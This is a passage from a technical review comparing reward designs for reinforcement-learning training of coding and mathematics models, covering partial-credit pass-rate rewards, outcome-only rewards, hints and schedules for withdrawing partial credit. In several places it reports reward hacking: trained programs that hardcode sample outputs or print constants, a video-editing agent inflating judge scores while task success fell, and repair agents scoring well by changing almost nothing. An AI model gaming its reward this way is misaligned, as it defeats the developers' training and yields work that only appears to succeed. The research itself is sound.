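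More usable groups can't explain the whole gain, because plain pass-rate reward provides them too. The paper's ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, separate the parts. These are the results with several attempts per problem:

| Reward | LiveCodeBench (pass@1, %) | Codeforces (pass@1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only, standard GRPO | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Pass rate alone | 29.64 | 29.41 |
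| Difficulty weights alone | 30.28 | 35.23 |
| Density-corrected weights alone | 31.14 | 37.62 |
| VeRPO without the test-level reward | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| Full VeRPO | 33.07 | 40.44 |

Plain pass-rate reward did worse than outcome-only reward on two sets of competition problems, Codeforces and LiveCodeBench. Difficulty weights helped only on Codeforces. The density correction improved scores on both, as the weighting view predicts.

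Without the test-level reward, VeRPO is outcome-only reward with minor changes, such as the discount for extra attempts, and it still scored 34.68 on Codeforces. About 3 of the 8.83 points therefore don't come from partial credit. The other 5.76 are the better estimate of what the weighted tests add.

Adding the separate reward for full solutions also helped without any density correction. With this addition, the pass-rate and difficulty-weighted rewards both scored between 35 and 36 on Codeforces. The pass-rate reward gained about 6 points, although the balance between easy and hard tests stayed the same. The extra reward roughly doubles the total reward for a full solution, which lowers the threshold for attempting one. A designer could get this part of the benefit without estimating the difficulty of any test.

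### Weights fixed by difficulty group

VeRPO's weights change whenever the model improves. A designer could instead estimate each test's difficulty once and keep the weights fixed. Xiaomi used a difficulty-based reward to train its language model MiMo (2025). According to Li and colleagues, the MiMo team grouped the tests by difficulty and divided partial credit among subtasks of the problem, so the reward was in effect a weighted sum of the tests passed.

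Grouping tests can keep the easy ones' share of the reward fixed, however many there are. If the eight easy tests in the example shared half of the reward and the two hard ones shared the other half, the short program would earn 0.5 instead of 0.8, and adding eighty more easy tests would not change that reward. But the MiMo team evaluated the reward only briefly, as one part of a larger training method, so we can learn little from its results about what the weights contributed.

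Li and colleagues tested a version of the idea in a controlled comparison. They had three models of different ability write programs for each problem and combined the pass rates on each test, counting the stronger models more. Within each problem, they labelled roughly the easiest third of the tests as easy, the hardest third as hard and the rest as medium. They gave harder tests more weight. If the models passed or failed nearly all the tests, they gave every test the same label.

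When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO, the reweighted reward reached a pass@1 of 40.4%, compared with 40.6% for outcome-only reward and 40.9% for plain pass-rate reward. Those differences are too small to rank the three. At pass@16, the reweighted reward reached 55.3% and outcome-only reward reached 57.6%. Giving hard tests more weight did not solve the problem in this experiment.

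The result is stronger evidence against simple reweighting than against VeRPO. Dividing each suite into thirds works badly when nearly all the tests are easy. In a suite of 100 tests with only five hard ones, the procedure could label about 33 as hard, and most of the extra weight would go to tests that almost every program passes. The labels also stayed the same as the model improved, and full solutions earned no separate reward. Li and colleagues call their version a best-effort approximation of MiMo's reward, because key details of that reward are not public.

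The two papers' results also conflict less than the Codeforces figure suggests. Li and colleagues trained their model to submit one program per problem, and in that setting VeRPO's average gain over outcome-only reward was only 1.26 points. Its gains were larger when the model could see the test results and try again. A program that passes a hard test may be more useful in that case, because the model can repair it on the next attempt.

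## The view that only full solutions should be rewarded

If better weights don't reliably help, a developer can drop partial credit and reward only full solutions. The developers of DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter programming model, did this. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this approach prevents the model from printing memorized answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the core problem.

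The drawback of rewarding only full solutions is that groups in which every attempt fails no longer produce an update. Supporters argue that the updates partial credit provides in those groups have little value, and that some forms of partial credit use a great deal of computing power.

### The same models trained on both rewards

Li and colleagues trained three models on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 newer ones. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem. The two runs in each pair differed only in the reward.

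| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, outcome-only (%) | Pass@1, pass-rate (%) | Pass@16, outcome-only (%) | Pass@16, pass-rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first under pass-rate reward, but the outcome-only run caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages of partial solutions while full solutions are scarce.

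By the end of training, pass-rate reward made almost no difference to pass@1 for the two 7-billion-parameter models and lowered it by 2.2 points for Qwen3-4B. It lowered pass@16 in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. These gaps amount to only a few problems. In the first comparison, the outcome-only model solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate model never solved, and the pass-rate model solved 8 that the outcome-only model never solved. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The four drops in pass@16 are not independent evidence, because the comparisons share the same test problems. The results are weak evidence that pass-rate reward does harm and stronger evidence that it brings no large benefit.

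The training problems are more revealing, because partial credit should help most on those that outcome-only training fails to solve. With the DeepSeek model under GRPO, the outcome-only run failed 819 problems. The pass-rate run solved 45 of these but failed 52 that the outcome-only run solved. The two runs agreed on the other 97% of problems. Li and colleagues did not compare two runs that used the same reward, so some or all of the disagreement could be due to chance. Neither the reweighted reward described earlier nor switching to outcome-only reward during training did better overall.

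### Does partial credit push towards a correct program?

Pass-rate reward gave the algorithm many more distinct scores to learn from, so Li and colleagues checked whether the resulting updates pointed in a useful direction. They took a copy of the DeepSeek model from early in its pass-rate training and looked at problems on which all 16 rollouts had failed. For each problem, they asked a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to write a program that passed every test. It succeeded on 392 of them.

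They then made one small GRPO update using only the 16 failed rollouts, and measured how it changed the logarithm of the probability of the correct program $y_{\text{full}}$:

$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x).$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the model after the update. A positive $\Delta$ means that learning from the failures made the correct program more likely.

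For these groups, $\Delta$ is exactly zero under outcome-only reward, and its values clustered tightly around zero under pass-rate reward. Adding a reworded copy of the correct program to each group produced a clearly more positive shift under both rewards. That comparison favors a positive shift, since making a reworded copy more likely will almost inevitably make the original more likely too.

The probe tracks a single correct program, written by a different model. An update could make other correct programs more likely without affecting this one. The result is also hard to reconcile with the learning curves, because the probe used a model from early in training, when pass-rate reward was ahead. Either that lead came from groups that did contain full solutions, or partial credit helped in a way the probe missed.

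Li and colleagues also updated the model on one failed rollout at a time. In many of the 20 groups they picked at random, some of these updates made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects largely cancelled out.

For example, in one problem the program receives a grid of integers and must replace each entry with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplies the whole grid into a single enormous integer and divides it by each entry in turn. It passes 84% of the tests but runs out of time on the rest. Another attempt takes the remainder after every multiplication, which keeps the numbers small, but it contains a logical error and passes fewer tests. The first attempt earns a higher pass-rate reward, although Li and colleagues consider the second more helpful. It is debatable how close the second attempt is to a full solution, because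 dividing a remainder by an entry doesn't generally give the right answer, so a correct program has to build each product differently.

To find out how common such cases are, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one. They counted a failure as helpful if it was close to the correct program and needed only small fixes, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic fitted to the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had failures of both kinds. In 36.5% of those 318, the best-scoring harmful attempt passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, at least one harmful attempt had a positive advantage while at least one helpful attempt had a negative one.

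The second figure sounds worse than it is. With 16 rollouts, one attempt of each kind is enough to count as a conflict, even if the other 14 push the model in the right direction. The figure also depends on the judge. It fell to between 21.5% and 26.6% when GPT-5.4 did the labelling, depending on how the instructions were worded, and to 21.7% when DeepSeek-R1 was given stricter instructions. The first figure was steadier, staying between 29% and 37% for every judge and wording.

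In about a third of the mixed groups, a harmful attempt has a higher pass rate than every helpful one. This is a reason to distrust the pass rate, but it supports finding a better partial score as much as it supports giving no partial credit.

### Faulty tests and software repair

Outcome-only reward depends on every test being right. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a programming model trained on synthetic problems, and about 5.27% of the tests in its data have a wrong label. If these errors were independent, about two-thirds of 20-test suites would contain at least one. A correct program would then fail and receive a reward of 0. Under pass-rate reward, it would lose only 0.05 for each faulty test, and part of that loss would cancel out because every rollout in the group is scored on the same tests.

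This is an advantage of pass-rate reward, although the harm under outcome-only reward would mostly be lost data. If no correct program can pass the suite, every attempt in the group will usually fail. Errors may also be concentrated in a few suites, which would leave more problems usable.

*X-Coder* also looked for the tricks that worried DeepCoder's developers, inspecting 700 programs from a model trained with pass-rate reward. Fifty-six had sample inputs and outputs hardcoded, and four printed a constant or some other degenerate guess. All but one of these 60 programs failed every hidden test. There was no matching model trained with outcome-only reward, so it is unclear whether pass-rate reward made the tricks more common.

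Pass-rate reward has a more serious problem in software repair, where an agent edits an existing project to fix a reported fault. Most of a project's tests check features that already work, so an agent can safely get a high score by doing almost nothing. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on such tasks, and its performance collapsed early under pass-rate reward. Among the edits that changed the score, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress. Edits that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantages.

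Xu and colleagues kept partial credit but changed how it was calculated. They combined tests that the same edits passed and failed, so a hundred tests of one feature could count as one. A combined test got more weight when fewer distinct kinds of edit passed it, and no weight when every edit passed. A model trained with this reward solved 35.83% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults from real software projects, compared with 34.63% when only full solutions were rewarded. On the Python problems in the harder SWE-bench Pro, it solved 19.88% compared with 16.54%. Also crediting useful intermediate versions of the code raised the scores to 38.30% and 20.16%.

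Xu and colleagues also adapted VeRPO's weights to these tasks. The adapted weights matched outcome-only reward on the first benchmark and beat it by about 3 points on the second. The 1.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified could easily be noise, since Xu and colleagues used only one training seed. The larger gains suggest that carefully built partial credit can beat outcome-only reward in software repair, which Li and colleagues did not test.

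### The cost of scoring each step

Pass-rate reward takes little extra compute, because outcome-only training has to run the tests anyway. Mathematics has no unit tests, and scoring the steps of a solution can take far more compute than producing it. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured the compute used to score steps with Monte Carlo rewards.

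Their method cuts each solution at five points and has the model finish it several times from each cut. The share of these continuations that reach the right answer estimates how promising the solution was at that point. The reward for each segment is the change in that estimate from its start to its end. If one of four continuations succeeds from the first cut and three of four from the second, the segment between them gets a reward of 0.5.

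The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with a budget of 12.25 million generated tokens (word fragments). That budget allowed 584 updates with outcome-only reward but only 50 with step rewards. With four continuations per cut, the continuations made up 91% of the text generated during training.

After the same number of updates, step rewards led by 1.5 percentage points. They trailed by 14.3 points at equal tokens and by 7.8 points at equal training time. The gap at equal time is smaller because the model never trains on the continuations, and a computer can generate them quickly in large batches. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the gap to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal time.

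In the equal-time comparisons, both methods stopped when the faster one had used up its tokens. In another experiment, with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues trained models with four kinds of step reward for as long as outcome-only training took to use its whole budget. None of the four scored higher than outcome-only training. The two closest scored 1.1 points lower, and for one of them the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

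They also replaced the continuations with a small learned predictor of success. One version scored 0.7 points higher than outcome-only reward at equal tokens, but 0.7 points lower at equal time because the predictor took time to fit.

These results concern efficiency, and a developer with computing power to spare might still prefer the reward that improves the model more per update. The models in these comparisons had at most 4 billion parameters and worked on mathematics problems with numeric answers. The efficiency argument also doesn't apply to pass-rate reward, so it can't explain the results of Li and colleagues.

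Singh and colleagues give a reason for caution about the gradient probe. They compared the part of the update that only a step-level reward can produce with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy. The two agreed closely, with a cosine of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. But adding the reward to GRPO with a low weight made no detectable difference after the same number of updates, and a high weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. Since a single step can look good and still lead to poor training, a neutral result like the one Li and colleagues found may not predict the outcome of a long run.

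Developers who reward only outcomes can also use computing power to choose better problems. Singh and colleagues predicted the model's chance of success on 24 candidate problems and trained mostly on those with a predicted chance closest to one half, where a group of attempts is likely to contain both successes and failures. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for one model and 0.8 for another, but four other models showed no significant gain on the same set of problems. Doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary outcome-only training helped almost as much. Choosing problems this way also means training less on those the model never solves.

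### Problems that no attempt solves

The main objection to outcome-only reward is still all-fail groups, which are common on hard problems. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics collection and found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems.

The objection is weaker for problems that the model solves very rarely. Qu and colleagues took 256 problems that a model had failed 128 times each, then trained that model on them with outcome-only reward. Pass@1 on those problems rose from 0.57% to 13.55%. This was possible because the model could already solve such problems occasionally. With a 0.57% chance of success per attempt, it would fail 128 times in a row almost half the time. A training group of eight rollouts would contain a success about once in 22 groups, and training on each success makes the next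 one more likely.

If the success rate is zero, outcome-only reward has nothing to reinforce. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this case with a task of finding a path through a graph. Methods that added intermediate rewards, encouraged varied attempts or improved credit assignment all failed when the model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set worked, with no change to the algorithm. So partial credit may not help in the one case where outcome-only reward is certain to fail.

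In experiments by Qu and colleagues, however, adding easier problems made the model worse at the hard ones. They attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the model's performance on problems that already earn rewards and slows progress on the others. In a small experiment that paired one hard problem with one easy one, a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an unrelated one slowed it considerably. This may explain why the two papers' results differ, since easier examples of the same graph task are probably more like the related problem.

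### Hints instead of partial credit

Qu and colleagues' method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), gives the model the beginning of a known solution as a hint. For each hard problem, they try beginnings of increasing length and keep the shortest one from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random beginning that covers less than a quarter of the solution. The prompt tells the model to study the partial solution and complete it. Half of the training prompts include the hint, and the other half are the same problems without it.

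The reward still depends only on the outcome. If the opening lines of the general algorithm raised the model's success rate on the ten-test problem from 5% to 25%, the share of groups of four in which every attempt fails would drop from 81% to 32%, while the short program would still get no reward. The model also can't be rewarded for the part of the solution it was given.

The table shows results on the hard training problems and on a separate test, the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

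| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 (%) | Hard set, pass@16 (%) | HMMT, pass@1 (%) | HMMT, pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.57 | 7.42 | 29.06 | 52.99 |
| Hard | 13.55 | 32.89 | 31.04 | 63.79 |
| Hard, with hints | 15.50 | 42.53 | 37.81 | 67.49 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.22 | 23.81 | 37.19 | 62.81 |
| Hard and 256 easy, with hints | 14.32 | 38.93 | 38.12 | 67.15 |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.24 | 25.12 | 37.03 | 60.07 |
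| Hard and about 1,000 easy, with hints | 13.98 | 36.42 | 40.45 | 70.38 |

When the model trained only on hard problems, hints raised pass@1 on the hard set by about 2 points and pass@16 by almost 10. Hints helped far more when the model trained on more easy problems than hard ones, which is closer to how developers usually train. In that mix, pass@1 on the hard set was only 2.24% without hints.

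The hard set consists of training problems, so some of the improvement may be memorization. The HMMT scores are better evidence of general skill. Hints raised pass@1 on HMMT by 6.8 points when the model trained only on hard problems, but by 0.9 and 3.4 points when it trained on the two mixtures.

Training the model to imitate the same solutions worked much worse. After training on the full solutions, it reached a pass@1 of 2.00% on the hard set, and its HMMT score fell below the starting model's. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between human solutions and the model's own way of reasoning. POPE avoids the problem because it puts the hint in the prompt and trains the model only on text the model writes itself.

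Qu and colleagues think the model learns to succeed without the hint because it often goes back over the hint's steps as it reasons, and so practises from points in the reasoning it could reach unaided. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or mentioning anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them, as their explanation predicts.

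POPE needs problems with known solutions, and the article *Reinforcement Learning With Hints* points out that these solutions can be expensive to obtain in some fields. Qu and colleagues think hints may also fail when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires. They did not compare POPE with partial credit, so their results don't show which would work better when both are available. A developer who has unit tests but no reference solution can't use POPE and may still need partial credit on the hardest problems.

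## The view that partial credit should come first and then be withdrawn

Outcome-only reward fails when the model never finds a full solution, and pass-rate reward, which gives partial credit, can keep the model from getting past partial solutions. A developer can try to avoid both problems by giving partial credit first, to bring full solutions within reach, and then switching to outcome-only reward. The best evidence for this approach comes from a set of artificial puzzles, but a similar schedule brought no gain on ordinary programming problems.

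### A puzzle the model could not solve

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested the approach on their own benchmark, DELTA. Some of its problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots, each carrying a strip of coloured tape. A factory can remove colours from the front of the tape, add colours to the end, and route the robot according to the colours on the tape. The researchers replaced the game's drawings with a new text language and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions during pretraining. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

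Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on 742 HAS puzzles, with 48 puzzles per update and 16 rollouts per puzzle. With outcome-only reward, the model made no progress because every attempt failed.

Pass-rate reward helped at first, but the scores levelled off after about 100 steps, when full solutions still made up less than 0.01% of attempts. Partial scores are easy to earn here. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which the tape lacks the pattern.

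In a third run, the researchers first used pass-rate reward, then switched to outcome-only reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the rate of full solutions stayed below 1%. Then it rose abruptly, and the trained model solved nearly all the test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call this rise grokking, a term for the sudden improvement some neural networks show after a long period without progress.

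### Why the switch can work

Each update used 768 rollouts. If the warm-up raised the rate of full solutions to 0.01%, one would appear about every 13 updates, or about 35 times in 450 updates. This is enough for outcome-only reward to start working. Under GRPO, a lone full solution among 16 rollouts has an advantage of +3.87, while each of the 15 failures has −0.26. Reinforcing each success makes the next one more likely, so progress speeds up.

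In one effort to shorten the flat stretch, the researchers saved successful attempts and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The rise then came earlier, which supports the view that a shortage of full solutions causes the delay, although training converged more slowly afterwards.

Pass-rate reward didn't build on the same rare successes, even though it also gives a full solution the highest score. It can reinforce partial solutions at the same time. Suppose four attempts at the ten-test problem pass 7, 7, 2 and 10 tests. With pass-rate reward, GRPO gives the full solution an advantage of +1.22 and each seven-test program +0.17, so training still makes the short program more likely. With outcome-only reward, the full solution gets +1.73 and each of the other three attempts gets −0.58.

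Groups without any full solution make the difference larger. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group of 16 in 625 contains a full solution. Under pass-rate reward, each of the other 624 pushes the model towards its best-scoring partial program whenever scores within the group differ. After the switch, these groups have no effect, and only the groups with a full solution change the model.

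### Other models and puzzles

Sun and colleagues saw the same long flat stretch and sudden rise in three more runs. One trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, on the HAS puzzles. Another trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on REGEX, a related family with more general patterns, and performance eventually collapsed when training continued after the rise. In the third, the same Qwen model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and its rate of full solutions jumped to about 70% near step 200. This third run is evidence that sudden rises are common, but it used outcome-only reward from the start, so it doesn't show that a warm-up helps.

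A separate comparison on REGEX tests the warm-up directly. The model could already solve a few of these puzzles, so it could earn some reward even when only full solutions counted. It improved faster and more steadily with 100 steps of pass-rate reward first than with outcome-only reward throughout, where progress was slow and sometimes reversed. The listed settings include only one random seed, so chance could account for part of the difference.

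The warm-up failed on a harder family called PREPEND. Pass-rate scores rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never produced a full solution. Prakash and Buvanesh similarly found that intermediate rewards on their graph task did not help a model that never succeeded, though easier examples did.

Training on the right easier puzzles could also replace the warm-up on HAS. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on three basic families, then on either REGEX or COMPR, a family of about equal difficulty in which the factory treats the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold. After REGEX, the model learned to solve almost all of the HAS puzzles, but after COMPR its success rate on them stayed low. REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns, while COMPR involves arithmetic. With a warm-up, developers don't have to find a suitable family of easier problems.

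### The same schedule on ordinary programming problems

In their comparison of rewards, Li and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a warm-up, using pass-rate reward for the first 256 of 768 steps and outcome-only reward for the rest. It reached a pass@1 of 40.6%, the same as with outcome-only reward throughout. Its pass@16 was 57.8%, compared with 57.6% for outcome-only reward and 55.6% for pass-rate reward. The switch may have undone some harm from pass-rate reward, but the 2.2-point difference in pass@16 between the warm-up and pass-rate reward throughout is about nine test problems.

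| | Sun and colleagues, HAS puzzles | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 742 from one family | 3,521 from two mixed collections |
| Rollouts per update | 768 | 1,024 |
| Outcome-only reward alone | No progress | 40.6% pass@1 |
| Steps after the switch | About 450 flat, then a sudden rise | 512 |
| Result of the switch | Nearly 100% solved | 40.6% pass@1 |

One possible reason the results differ is that some models succeeded more often without partial credit. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on outcomes solved 77% of the training problems at least once. Starting with partial credit might save time on those problems, but the model doesn't need it. It could matter more on the remaining 819, but solving a few more of them would barely change an average.

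Success rates can't be the whole explanation, though. The warm-up helped on REGEX, where the model already had some success, and failed on PREPEND, where it had none. Shang and colleagues also found that starting probabilities don't fully determine what the model learns. With partial credit, the model sometimes learned only the easier of two constraints when one was much easier than the other. In other cases with a similar imbalance, it learned both quickly, even though it failed to learn under outcome-only reward.

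The similarity of the HAS puzzles is a more convincing explanation. They all require the same kind of factory, so solving one helps with the rest. The contrast between REGEX and COMPR shows how much this shared structure matters. In a mixed collection, solving one problem may help little with the next. The model also returned to Li and colleagues' problems less often, seeing each about nine times after the switch, compared with about 29 times for each HAS puzzle during the 450 flat steps.

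The switch may also have come at the wrong time. Li and colleagues report only one switching point, which left 512 steps for outcome-only reward. If a narrow family of puzzles needs 450 steps before performance rises, a hard problem in a mixed collection could need many more. Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems a model never solves. Doing this in a mixed collection, with and without a warm-up, would show whether the average hides a benefit.

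### Schedules for withdrawing partial credit

A hard switch is the simplest way to withdraw partial credit. Developers can also reduce it gradually, by mixing the two rewards with a weight $\lambda_t$ that depends on the training step $t$:

$$R_t(x,y) = \lambda_t\,R_{\text{pass}}(x,y) + (1-\lambda_t)\,R_{\text{out}}(x,y).$$

A full solution always earns 1, and a failed attempt earns its pass rate multiplied by $\lambda_t$. The table gives three schedules that depend only on time, with weights for a withdrawal over $N = 80$ steps. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) uses these formulas to withdraw a teacher model's guidance, but they work equally well for partial credit.

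| Schedule | Weight $\lambda_t$ | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard switch | 1 up to step $N$, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear decay | $\max(1 - t/N,\ 0)$ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cosine decay | $\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+\cos\left(\pi \min(t,N)/N\right)\right]$ | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |

In the ten-test example, the short program for the easy cases earns $0.7\lambda_t$. If attempts at the general algorithm succeed 5% of the time and otherwise earn nothing, they earn more on average than the short program once $\lambda_t$ falls below 0.05/0.7, or about 0.07. This happens at step 75 with linear decay, at step 67 with cosine decay and at step 81 with the hard switch.

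Under GRPO, however, decaying partial credit gradually is nearly the same as removing it all at once if the model almost never succeeds, because shrinking the credit doesn't change the advantages in a group where every attempt fails. With linear decay, the short program gains as much probability from such a group at step 79 as at step 1, and then nothing from step 80 on.

A schedule can also respond to the model's progress. A simple version keeps a running average $m_t$ of the success rate $\bar p_t$ in each batch and lowers the weight as the average rises:

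$$m_t = \beta\,m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar p_t, \qquad \lambda_t = 1 - m_t.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ and $m_0 = 0$, if a model begins to succeed half of the time, the weight falls to 0.95 after one update and 0.67 after ten. The averaging prevents a single lucky batch from ending partial credit too soon. *ChipSeek* (2025), which trains models to write hardware designs, smooths its weights similarly. It tracks a separate success rate for each auxiliary reward, such as the one for valid syntax, and shifts the emphasis to working designs as the model masters the basics. *ToolSample* (2025) instead uses recent rewards to decide when to move between three fixed sets of weights. The first set favours correct formatting, and the last favours correct parameter values.

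Progress-based rules can take effect at very different times on different tasks. In *Guide, Then Let Go*, the same rule withdrew the teacher after 52 updates on simulated household tasks and after 29 on online shopping and elementary science tasks.

Potential-based shaping needs extra care if the weight changes in the middle of an attempt. Suppose an agent raises its program's pass rate from 0 to 0.7 and gains 0.7 in shaping reward. If the weight then drops to 0.5 and the agent gives up, it loses only 0.35 and keeps the other half for an unfinished program. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the form that keeps the guarantee:

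$$F_k = \gamma\,w_{k+1}\,\Phi(s') - w_k\,\Phi(s),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight at step $k$. The agent then gains 0.35 for the improvement and loses 0.35 when it gives up. The problem doesn't arise if the weight changes only between updates, so that each rollout has a single weight from start to finish.

### Which schedule works best

He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, compared schedules for a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward for the answer and three auxiliary rewards, for finding enough evidence, reasoning well and correcting mistakes. Their schedule multiplies the auxiliary rewards by

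$$a_t = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\dfrac{t-0.9T}{10}\right)},$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps. The weight stays close to 1 for most of a long run, falls to 0.5 when 90% of the steps are over, and never quite reaches zero. In a run of 200 steps it would still be 0.95 at step 150 and 0.12 at the end.

This schedule came first or second on all four test sets. Linear decay did worst, with an average drop of 2.35 percentage points in exactly correct answers. Fixed weights gave fairly stable results but did not do as well as the late drop. He and colleagues suggest that linear decay removed the auxiliary rewards too soon. But they also tried a fast decay, which should have done worse than linear decay if it removed the rewards even sooner. The gap could also be due to chance, because one of the four test sets has only 125 questions but counts for a quarter of the average.

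Other comparisons give different rankings. *AlphaSAGE* (2025) describes a system that searches for formulas to predict stock returns, with extra rewards for novelty and structure. Linear decay of those rewards did best, exponential decay was close behind, and constant weights did worse. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) used separate rewards for format and correctness to train language models to call software tools. An abrupt change in the balance between the two rewards lowered performance, while a gradual change improved it.

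*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), a robotics paper, suggests that abrupt changes of reward might do harm because its agents learn estimates of each action's long-run value, and a sudden change can make those estimates wrong all at once. A very slow transition might waste computing power. The problem with sudden changes applies less to GRPO and RLOO, which don't learn value estimates. This may be why the hard switch did no visible damage in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

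Some evidence supports the opposite order. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter programming model with a curriculum that began with binary reward and then moved to partial credit for programs that had valid syntax, ran without crashing or produced some output. On 100 test problems, 63% of the model's programs had valid syntax after this curriculum, compared with 27% after training on partial credit from the start. Binary reward alone left the model worse than it had been after ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

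These results provide little evidence about full solutions. The model wrote a program that passed at least one test for only 9% of the problems, and the partial credit rewarded valid syntax directly. A model this weak may first need to learn to write programs that run, which is an earlier stage than the one Sun and colleagues studied. This is work in progress on a single small model, so it is only a weak reason to reverse the usual order.

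### Withdrawing too late or too early

If partial credit stays too long, the model can get better at earning it while getting worse at the task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes this in agents that edit videos, where a judge model scores each turn. When the weight on the judge's scores was fixed, the scores kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. In all but one type of task, the agent ended up worse than one trained only on outcomes. It may have overused the behaviours the judge scored highly and run out of turns to finish the edit.

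Reducing the weight on partial credit to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. On the remaining type of task, Fine Cut, the agent improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 with outcome-only reward. The researchers chose this window after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, so a developer with a new task might need to do a similar trial run first. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues never withdrew the partial credit that taught their Lua model to print "0".

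Withdrawing partial credit late can also make the switch to outcome-only reward less effective, because by then the model may almost never produce attempts that this reward could reinforce.

If partial credit ends before the model produces any full solutions, outcome-only reward has nothing to reinforce, and the model stops improving. On the PREPEND puzzles, switching at any point during the warm-up would have been too early.

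Tying the weight to the success rate would have failed on the HAS puzzles if success meant a full solution, although it seems to avoid both mistakes. Full solutions stayed below 0.01% under pass-rate reward, so $\lambda_t = 1 - m_t$ would have stayed above 0.9999 and the switch that worked would never have happened. A rule that waits for the pass rate to level off would have switched after about 100 steps, but on PREPEND it would have switched to outcome-only reward before the model had found a single full solution.

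## The view that rewards should measure progress towards the solution

Withdrawing partial credit limits the damage from a reward that the model can earn without solving the problem. A developer could instead look for a reward that is safe to keep throughout training. On this view, step rewards should measure whether a step brings the attempt closer to a full solution, but most measure whether the step is correct.

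### True steps and useful steps

Suppose a model has to prove that $n^3-n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$. One attempt lists examples and stops. Another factors the expression but then makes a claim that is false because two of the three factors are even whenever $n$ is odd. The table gives invented probabilities that a competent solver would complete the proof if they continued from each step, starting at 0.20 for a blank page.

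| Attempt | Step | Correct? | Chance of finishing | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | $n=2$ gives 6 | Yes | 0.20 | 0 |
| Examples | $n=3$ gives 24 | Yes | 0.20 | 0 |
| Examples | $n=4$ gives 60 | Yes | 0.20 | 0 |
| Factoring | $n^3-n=(n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$ | Yes | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| Factoring | One of three consecutive numbers is divisible by 3 | Yes | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Factoring | Exactly one of the three is even | No | 0.70 | −0.10 |

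A scorer that checks correctness gives the examples full marks and the factoring attempt two out of three. If it adds up the correct steps, the model can raise its reward by listing more examples. A scorer that measures progress gives the list 0, however long it is, and the factoring attempt 0.50. Changing "exactly one" to "at least one" would nearly complete the factoring proof.

### Measuring progress with a second model

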